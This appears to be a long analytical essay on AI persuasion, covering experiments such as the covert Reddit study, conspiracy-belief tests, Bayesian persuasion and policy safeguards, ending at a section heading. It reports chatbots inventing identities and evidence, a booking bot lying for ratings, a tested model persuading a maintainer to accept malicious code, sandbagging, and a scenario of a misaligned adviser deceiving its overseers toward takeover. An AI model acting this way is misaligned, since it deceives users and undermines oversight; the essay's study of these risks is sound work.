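People in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and would probably lose more users.

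Even open persuasion may work less well on ordinary voters than on people who take surveys for money. In a separate test on Prolific, one conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the assistant's two models and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 among the voters. The Prolific samples were small, and the voters had already answered questions about basic income for weeks, so the difference may have other causes.

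### Why an effect might not be visible yet

One reply to this evidence is that it is too early to see AI's effect on elections. AI first beat champion debaters in experiments that began in October 2025, when campaigns had only a year left before the midterms and little experience with persuasive chatbots. If slow adoption explains why AI's influence isn't visible yet, that influence should appear over the next few elections, although experience alone won't make voters want to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

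Safeguards in public models might also be limiting persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, so a propagandist could switch to it when other models refused. These refusals can't explain the lack of an effect in elections, because commercial models readily argue for ordinary policies, as they did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

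Covert persuasion is harder to rule out. OpenAI reports only the influence operations it has caught, and those it missed may be more effective. But people could make this argument no matter how little evidence of persuasion they found, so it needs independent support. Some comes from an experiment in which AI accounts argued on a public forum for four months without users suspecting them.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

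The Zurich experiment mentioned earlier took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the results, describes three ways of writing the replies. The first gave a model only the post. The second added the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas.

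For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went online after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it wouldn't seem suspiciously fast.

| Author of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained to imitate successful comments | 9% |
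| Human users | 3% |

The system used imitation and search, two of the methods in the conjecture, on people who had not signed up for a study. Imitation did worse than ordinary prompting, but this isn't a clean comparison because the other two methods drew on several models. Every method used the tournament, so the experiment doesn't show how much search helped. Personal details made no clear difference.

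The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the 583 that the posters later deleted. Even if none of those had produced a delta, the overall success rate would have been about 7 percent, more than twice the human rate, assuming the three methods had equal shares of the posts. The human rate includes hasty comments by people with no special skill, but the AI that saw only the post also did better than about 96 percent of the forum's experienced persuaders, who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

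This is the best evidence that AI's advantage can hold outside the laboratory. But it comes from people who had asked others to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to get their attention, and they gave up nothing by awarding a delta.

The AI accounts often invented identities. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released after the experiment became public. In 43 percent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how persuasive the same models would have been without inventing these experiences.

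Users had not consented to the experiment, including the guesses about their ethnicity and politics. The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that a member of the research team had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. They did not tell the moderators about the experiment until 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

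The moderators called the experiment wrong and rejected the excuse that nobody had done such a study before, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken down, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

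Evidence like this will probably remain rare. Researchers who ask for consent have to warn people that someone may try to persuade them, which can put them on their guard. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so even that experiment didn't fully reproduce the conditions in which people have no reason to expect persuasion.

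## When persuasion becomes manipulation, and what it does to epistemic autonomy

Some of the AI accounts on Reddit invented professions and traumas. Nearly everyone would call this manipulation, because readers gave weight to made-up experiences. Most AI persuasion is harder to classify. The models that beat champion debaters argued openly and gave people dozens of factual claims. If this counts as manipulation, so does what many teachers and lawyers do. Otherwise, a system could become superhuman at persuasion without manipulating anyone.

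### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose a shopping assistant works out from a woman's messages that she is tired and lonely, and picks that moment to suggest an expensive coat. She sees the suggestion but not the reason for its timing, so she can't allow for it.

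But people also manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that the parent knows about the pressure and can take it into account, so nagging is merely annoying. But most people would still call a guilt trip manipulative.

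Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. This is more plausible if it means that a manipulator makes someone's reasoning go wrong, for example by giving them a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Such influence can be manipulative even if the person notices it. Taken strictly, the idea covers little except hypnosis and a mostly fictional kind of subliminal advertising, and if any influence other than a reason counts as bypassing reason, it covers even wearing a suit to a job interview.

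In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making. They class that damage as a process harm, because it comes from how the system persuades, and any harm that follows from the decision as an outcome harm.

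Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. A friend might manipulate a woman into staying away from an abusive partner, and we may be glad that it worked but still think the friend should have looked for a better way to help her. The distinction also matters in practice, because a developer can search a transcript for invented facts or false urgency but rarely finds out what the user did next.

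### Why a true belief can still be a loss

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. It doesn't require working everything out alone. The philosopher McKenna points out in *Sophistry on Steroids* that we owe much of our knowledge to other people. A patient who believes a doctor because the doctor is qualified and has been right before is still assessing reasons.

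Suppose a chatbot sets out to convince a man that a vaccine is safe, which it is. It makes up a story about a nurse who has given the vaccine to thousands of children without a problem. The man now believes something true, but the same story would have convinced him if the vaccine had been dangerous. If researchers later discover a real risk, he will weigh their evidence against the made-up story. And if he finds out that the chatbot invented the nurse, he may give up a true belief.

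*Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous is a question for experiments. This seems right about single beliefs. The man with the vaccine was tricked once, and his ability to weigh evidence may be as good as ever.

Experiments by Costello and colleagues offer some evidence on this. A model first argued for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that it might have lied, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

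People could therefore still revise their beliefs when they had a reason to, but someone had to give them that reason, and a real manipulator wouldn't. The participant who went from 49 to 99 to 10 in one sitting also doesn't seem to have assessed the evidence well the first time. Habit is probably a greater danger to epistemic autonomy than any one conversation, since a person who always accepts what a chatbot tells them will rarely come across the correction.

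### More true claims than anyone could check

Without limits on its speed and length, the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spent reading and typing. Nobody can check claims that quickly. Suppose, to make the case harder, that all of them were true.

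Persuading people with a large number of claims hides little, since every claim is on the screen, but people may not realise that the number itself is affecting them. Whether this exploits a weakness depends on why it works. People who understand and weigh each claim are simply learning fast. But if the length of the list impresses them, the method exploits a weakness, because an equally long list for the other side would have worked just as well.

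El-Sayed and colleagues regard arguing in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same should apply to arguments made too quickly to assess, because a person can't be rationally convinced by a reason they have no time to think about.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. One group would read the claims at the AI's usual pace, while another would read the same claims with as much time as they liked to look things up. If the second group changed their views about as much as the first, the claims themselves were persuasive. If most of the effect disappeared, the first group had been persuaded mainly by the pace rather than by a good argument.

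A person who can't check the claims has to trust whoever makes them. That can be reasonable if the source has earned that trust, but people who seldom notice false claims are in a poor position to judge whether it has.

### True claims selected to mislead

A drug company's chatbot tells a patient that nine in ten people who took its new pill got better. It leaves out that nine in ten people who took a sugar pill also got better. The chatbot has given the patient a false belief using only true statements, which researchers call paltering.

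This is manipulation on all three accounts, because the omission is hidden, makes the patient's reasoning go wrong, and misrepresents the evidence. But every persuader leaves things out, and Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of why there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A defence lawyer also presents only one side, which is more acceptable because the jury knows this and will hear from the prosecution.

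Knowing about the selection and remembering that the chatbot has a side is not always enough to protect a person, even if the chatbot is honest. A famous example from economics shows why.

### A truthful prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and may choose what to investigate, but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly what the investigation was.

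With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30 percent chance of guilt is below the 50 percent needed to convict. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate to 60 percent by choosing a test, such as whether the defendant was near the scene of the crime, that every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones fail.

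Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones fail the test, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When a defendant fails, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50 percent

which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 defendants pass, and the judge acquits them.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
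| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The one the prosecutor chooses | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor can't win more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts only groups in which at least half are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. More generally, if the initial probability of guilt is p and the judge requires a probability of t to convict, the prosecutor can win a share p / t of cases, provided p is smaller than t.

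The last column is the disturbing one. The judge received accurate evidence, understood how the prosecutor had chosen it and reasoned correctly from it every time, but still got only 70 verdicts right, the same number as with no evidence, so only the prosecutor benefited from the investigation.

This would not count as manipulation under any of the three accounts. The prosecutor hid nothing and exploited no weakness. The judge ended up with no false beliefs about the probabilities and could still assess reasons. But someone with an interest in the verdict decided which reasons were available to assess, and epistemic autonomy does not protect against that.

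Honesty alone therefore doesn't protect people, even when they reason perfectly. A stricter standard of proof helps. If the judge required 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could win only about 33 cases, and about 3 of those defendants would be innocent. A second source of evidence also helps, since a defence lawyer would want to investigate the 60 people who failed the test, half of whom are innocent.

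Linch counts this kind of selection as a form of persuasion, along with lying and emotional pressure. An AI system that helps someone research a question could select evidence this way when it decides what to look up. Its user would be worse off than the judge, who knows what the test was and sees the result even when it favours the defendant. But a chatbot can leave out whatever doesn't help its case. A suspicious user could treat an omission as evidence against that case, but only if they knew what the chatbot might have mentioned.

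A less careful judge, who wrongly took any failed test as proof of guilt, would do even worse. The prosecutor could choose a test that every defendant fails, such as whether they were away from the city that week, and win all 100 cases without lying.

An honest persuader can change what the perfect judge does, but can't raise the judge's average belief. The judge starts at 30 percent and ends at 50 percent in 60 of 100 cases and at zero in the other 40, which still averages 30 percent. So when an AI moves the average belief of people in an experiment by 10 points or more, those people, unlike the perfect judge, either didn't expect the case to be so strong or failed to allow for the way it was selected.

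### A companion people trust for its warmth

Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, had reached 660 million users by 2020, according to *Artificial Influence*. By the company's own figures, Xiaoice sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine when people text each other. Users of a similar product, Replika, soon felt comfortable telling it intimate details of their lives. *Artificial Influence* describes a hypothetical user who asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner, and the partner names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, the partner might ask what the user thought, then gently cast doubt on one of the candidates.

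If the user doesn't know about the payment, the influence is hidden, which makes the manipulation easy to identify. The case is harder when the restaurant is labeled as a sponsor. The user then knows about the payment but may still go because the suggestion came from someone they love.

Trusting a warm person is often sensible. A friend who has been kind to you for ten years has given up a lot of time to do so, which is some evidence that the friend cares what happens to you. A company can make a chatbot warm to everyone at almost no cost, whatever the company wants from them. The chatbot's warmth is therefore poor evidence of goodwill, and no evidence that its advice about restaurants or candidates is good. A companion that uses warmth to keep users from asking questions they would otherwise ask is exploiting a weakness, with or without the label.

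This doesn't make warmth itself manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues put building trust and rapport in the middle of their ranking of risks, below deception and above personalisation, because trust makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as bad ones. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that people who said they trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI shifted less. They measured trust in AI generally, not in a companion, and didn't vary it at random. But if trust in a companion works the same way, it will make people easier to mislead as well as to inform.

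### Deception that nobody intended

Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to lie about failed flight bookings because lying earned better ratings from its simulated users. The researchers never asked it to lie.

Many definitions of manipulation require someone who intends it. McKenna suggests treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio, and looking for the intentions of the people who use it. This works well when a campaign tells a chatbot to attack an opponent, but not for the booking chatbot, because a company that sells flights wants its customers to have tickets.

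The philosopher Michael Klenk's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits better. Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do or believe what the manipulator wants. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings alone, and never checks how the chatbot earns them, is careless in this way. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues also covers the case, since it depends only on the output's likely effects.

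Jones and Bergen distinguish such behaviour from an ordinary mistake. They call a system deceptive if it influences people by giving them false beliefs, and strategically deceptive if it does so selectively, depending on its rewards or instructions. Investigators can test for strategic deception by changing the reward and seeing whether the falsehoods stop. A model that invented a date whatever its reward would be unreliable rather than strategically deceptive. The simulated prosecutors that invented evidence during reinforcement learning would count as strategically deceptive, because penalising fabrication and other forbidden tactics made them much rarer.

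Random mistakes and deception both mislead people. Developers can hope that more training will reduce a model's random mistakes, but if the reward favours deception, more training will probably make the model better at deceiving.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Persuasive AI would be much less worrying if it worked better for true conclusions than for false ones. The early evidence was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for months. Jones and Bergen note that the researchers partly attributed the effect to the model's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory, which few human opponents could match.

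But that study tested only one direction, whereas the 2026 experiments tested both. In those experiments, 91 percent of the theories people discussed were rated false in fact-checking.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
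| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The changes are in points on a 100-point belief scale. In the first experiment, random assignment to a model that promoted the theory or one that attacked it left the two groups nearly 26 points apart on average. Participants rated the promoting model as no more biased than the attacking one and its arguments as slightly stronger, so they would have had trouble noticing which side was misleading them.

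OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, but a simple instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by about 60 percent, with no clear change in the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reason is that in about 15 percent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made little real attempt to do so and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

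When the model did try, it kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect, though only 5.9 percent of its claims were clearly false. Even without the instruction, most of the standard model's claims for conspiracies were accurate. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in the others. The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random in that experiment, and some theories may have more suggestive facts around them. But the result fits the example of the prosecutor, who didn't need to lie to persuade.

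GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, behaved as if it had the instruction built in. When told to promote a conspiracy, it argued against the conspiracy in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three were allowed to invent evidence and did. Of the claims they made for conspiracies, 41 percent of Claude's were false, compared with 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Claude raised belief the most, so the models that made false claims more often were not more persuasive.

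Arguing for the truth produced very large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also favoured the truth, since they did not undo the effect of arguing against a conspiracy theory.

People therefore seem to respond to evidence without being able to tell, during the conversation, whether it is sound. They are more likely to end up believing the truth when the persuader has to stick to it, or when someone checks the claims afterwards. Everyone in these experiments began unsure, so the results may not hold for firm believers or people who find the theory absurd.

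### When a persuader with many facts informs people

McKenna defends people who change their minds because of a chatbot. Suppose someone hears a chatbot's good arguments against raising taxes, thinks them over and becomes less sure that taxes should rise. It is hard to see what is irrational about that. Chatbots make mistakes, but so do people, and most of us don't have a trustworthy expert to call about every subject. On this view, an AI that persuades people by giving them facts they didn't know does what we want a good teacher to do.

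In the experiments with debaters, people who talked to the faster, wordier AI said they had learned more, and perhaps they had. But feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed, since people also felt they were learning more from the model that promoted conspiracies.

A better test is whether people's answers become more accurate. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude raised people's average score from 70.2 to 82.4 percent when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. If Claude took each side equally often, they would average 68.8 percent, slightly less than they scored alone. The facts it offers would improve their scores only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time. If it did so 90 percent of the time, they would average nearly 80 percent.

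A chatbot that argues for whatever its operator chooses has no such connection. McKenna compares it to the sophists of ancient Greece, who in the popular picture charged to teach people how to argue for any conclusion. The individual facts it offers may still be worth hearing, but the listener learns nothing from the fact that it is arguing for a particular conclusion.

Many political questions have no settled answer to check against. For these, McKenna suggests that people need a representative supply of arguments, with the main ones on every side and the weaker ones in proportion. People will disagree about what is representative, just as they disagree about the questions themselves. But some cases are clearly unrepresentative, such as hearing 37 claims for one side and none for the other.

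Unlike most human advocates, a chatbot can easily correct its own one-sided argument. After hearing it argue for a policy, a person can ask it to argue just as hard against the policy and to say which facts it left out the first time. The person would probably end up closer to their original view than the people in the experiments did, and any change that remained would be better evidence of what the facts support.

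## Who could use such a system, and what safeguards exist

Asking a chatbot to argue the other side helps only if it does so honestly, and whoever controls it may not want it to. A campaign or a criminal could use a superhuman persuader against other people. The firm that owns the model could choose what it argues for. A model that pursued aims nobody gave it could influence the people meant to oversee it.

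### Campaigns, fraudsters and states

Criminals and governments already use ordinary chatbots to influence people. AISI's December 2026 review mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies, and extremist groups that used it to recruit more people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

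These groups would benefit from a more persuasive model, but they would also benefit from one that was simply cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a limited supply of human workers has held back scams and disinformation. A fraudster can keep up a limited number of false romances at once, and a model removes that limit even if it is no more persuasive than the fraudster.

These groups may not lack persuasiveness. In one recent case, Russian operatives ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, seem to have produced much of what the organisation published. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT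 for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses. A model that wrote no better than an average press officer could do all this.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes many cases in which people combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. These sites and accounts still have to attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

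This is a good reason to doubt that a better persuader would soon swing elections, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would help fraudsters. Suppose a chatbot texts a million people and has long exchanges with 2,000 of them, roughly the rate for campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms. If it persuades 1 percent of those 2,000, a campaign gains 20 votes, while a fraudster who takes $5,000 from each person persuaded makes $100,000. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would bring another 20 votes or another $100,000, so the fraudster has more reason to pay for it. Some frauds need only one success, such as a false job applicant persuading an employer.

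Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots activists compete better against well-funded rivals. But if both sides use the same model, much of the advantage may cancel out, and the firm that supplies the model may have more influence over the result than either side.

### Firms that own the models

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every user has equal access. A supplier could do this without refusing anyone or lying. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. If both sides in a referendum campaign used the same model, and the firm had trained it to be brief when arguing for one of them, that side might lose a few points of persuasive effect in each conversation without noticing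 anything wrong.

The firm would risk getting caught. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 3,500 conversations for each side, so detecting one of 4 points takes about 220. At $3 per conversation, a newspaper could run that test for about $1,300. A difference wouldn't prove favouritism, because one side may have better arguments, but the newspaper could compare rival firms' models on the same question. Users might also notice. People in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues seem to have done so, since they rated the assistant with a hidden agenda as slightly more biased.

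Competition and testing should discourage a firm from biasing a publicly available model on a well-known question. They offer less protection if only some users get the biased version, or if the model is used inside a government department where outsiders can't test it.

Some of the best safeguards depend on a firm's power to decide what its model will argue for. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which most people would presumably welcome. But a firm that can stop its model from arguing for chemtrails can also stop it from arguing for a tax on AI companies. Refusing to argue for chemtrails is easy to defend because the theory is false. Many political questions can't be settled that way, so it matters who decides what the model will refuse to argue for and whether users can find out.

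A firm may also gain influence it didn't plan for. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen reports that people sought more companionship from AI over time while enjoying it less. People became most attached to AI that was moderately relationship-seeking. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select features that seem good at first but harm users later. If attached users also trust the companion's opinions, the firm that owns it will have a way to persuade them.

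### AI systems that influence their overseers

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning aims their developers didn't intend, could influence the people who audit them. In the summer of 2026, a model that AISI was testing on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one such challenge. This shows that a model can turn to persuading people when that helps with a technical task. It isn't evidence of a hidden long-term plan, because the model was pursuing the task its testers had set.

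Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important AI abilities to worry about. Linch also thinks AI is already within the human range at persuasion and is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best humans in the near future. Superhuman persuasion would then be key to many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI to take control from people. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs while people are making decisions about advanced AI, or entrench preferences they would have given up after better reflection.

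Linch's idea of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. A general who opposes a coup may join it if convinced that all the other generals will. An AI adviser that told each general this could make a false claim come true. The adviser would have to persuade only a few people, so the difficulty of reaching millions of voters would be no protection.

The claim that AI is within the human range of persuasiveness has good experimental support, but the evidence is much weaker for the conjecture that it will soon go far beyond the best humans. Since writing most of the essay, and after a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. The order matters because AI systems that could do the research themselves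 might need to persuade fewer people.

### Why people would have good reason to trust the adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a dangerous persuader as a politician's excellent AI adviser, rather than the pushy salesman people tend to imagine. In the scenario, the politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is working against the politician. A think tank report and emails from constituents appear to support this claim, but AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

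The politician's trust is reasonable, and someone who distrusted every piece of advice would decide more slowly than rivals who didn't. The AI would only need to make people believe something slightly surprising, as it had done many times before when it was right. The essay doesn't claim that it could make them believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

An adviser can build a good record and still lie about the most important decisions. If the politician checks 40 surprising claims and finds them all true, that shows the adviser is competent, but not that it is honest about those decisions. The politician would do better to check important claims than a random sample. If an adviser lies once in a thousand claims, someone who checks 5 percent of them at random has only a one in twenty chance of catching the lie.

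Some writers on AI risk add that a slight advantage over humans in persuasion would be enough to take power. Human dictators have gained power by winning over supporters, so an AI system could back several ambitious people and focus on those who made progress. The head of an AI company would be an obvious early target, because the company's products reach so many people. But dictators also benefited from wars, economic crises and armed followers, and most people with similar ambitions failed. These examples show that taking power may not require superhuman persuasion, but not that a slight advantage in persuasion would be enough.

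### Whether other advisers and institutions would catch a lie

The politician could check the first system's claims with a second AI system from another developer. This works only if the second system has access to the relevant evidence and no reason to go along with the first. Two copies of one model would probably share aims. Even if the second system exposed the lie, the politician might think it was an ordinary mistake or not know which system to believe. But exposure can reduce a persuader's influence. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, people who had apparently caught Claude being wrong followed its later advice less often.

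Institutions can also require several people to approve a dangerous request. Suppose three officials must approve it, and a persuader has a 10 percent chance of convincing each one. If the officials decide independently, the persuader will get all three approvals in 0.1 percent of attempts. A persuader with a 20 percent chance of convincing each official will succeed in 0.8 percent of attempts, eight times as often. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent for the weaker persuader and 98 percent for the stronger one.

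This supports the worry about a modest advantage, but it also shows how an institution can respond. If the institution investigates every refusal, the persuader won't get 500 attempts. If all three officials rely on the same AI-written summary, however, their decisions are no longer independent. In the worst case, persuading one official means persuading all three, and the stronger persuader's chance of success on each attempt rises from 0.8 percent to 20 percent.

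Sceptics reply that human advisers pose similar risks. Ministers have long had advisers who flattered them, hid evidence or worked for someone else, and governments cope by separating powers, requiring advisers to declare their interests and getting second opinions. These safeguards would help with AI too. An institution can also test an AI adviser in ways it can't test a person, for example by giving a thousand copies the same decision and varying one detail.

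But human advisers rarely all have the same hidden aim, whereas one model could advise the minister, the minister's staff and the think tank whose report they read. An adviser could also influence people without lying if, as Binder suggests, AI becomes very good at finding actions that benefit both sides. Such an action may help an official's career but be bad for the public. The comparison with human advisers is therefore a good reason to keep existing checks, but those checks may not work as well when the same model both gives the advice and helps to check it.

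### Laws and company policies

Safeguards can restrict how developers train a persuader and search for better replies, or how people use it afterwards. Of the eight safeguards below, three restrict only use, and one restricts only training or search.

| Safeguard | Restricts training or search | Restricts use |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Rarely | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Partly | Partly |
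| OpenAI's usage rules | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Partly | Yes |
| Tests of influence | Only if someone acts on the results | Only if someone acts on the results |
| Telling people that a speaker is an AI | No | Yes |
| Limits on speed and length | No | Yes |
| Withholding scored transcripts | Yes | No |

Penalties for forbidden tactics, like those that made the simulated prosecutors more honest, are also applied during training. But they depend on the developer wanting an honest persuader.

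Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to harmful effect. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

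The fake dating apps would probably meet all these conditions, but a chatbot that argued openly for a policy and made 37 mostly true claims probably would not. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, unless the work involves testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore train a superhuman persuader against simulated people without breaking the ban, as long as it didn't sell or use the system in a prohibited way.

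The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to governing training. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories have to consider these risks during development as well as before release. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

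The relevant part of the code also targets models trained with very large amounts of computing. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The smaller Llama model, whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points with a reward model, was trained with less than a tenth of that.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties dangerous abilities to safeguards. This was six months before the start of the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a customer from misusing a model, but they don't require OpenAI to do anything when a new model turns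 out to be much more persuasive.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold gives the company a reason to measure persuasion before release, but it concerns misuse by customers and doesn't address a firm that favours its own opinions. It also doesn't ensure that a model refuses harmful requests. When Kowal and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, it complied with almost every request to persuade people on extreme topics.

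Company rules are also limited because users can switch to other models. Anthropic has seen banned users move to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. A propagandist who switches may not lose much capability, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

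### Tests of influence

Governments and companies can't act on a threshold unless they know whether a model has reached it. AISI has run dozens of studies of how AI influences people, with more than 80,000 participants. There is no comparable evidence on what an AI adviser could do over several years inside a government, and a short experiment can't provide it.

AISI also tests safeguards and has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, although some are much harder to exploit than others. For certain malicious requests, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in how much effort experts needed to get past their safeguards.

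Testing is harder if the model might try to influence the result. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when instructed to, but had not seen one do so spontaneously by December 2025. A model that underperformed on persuasion tests would look like a weak persuader until someone relied on it. Developers could compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, but they might have few examples if it persuaded people only in rare, important cases.

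### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

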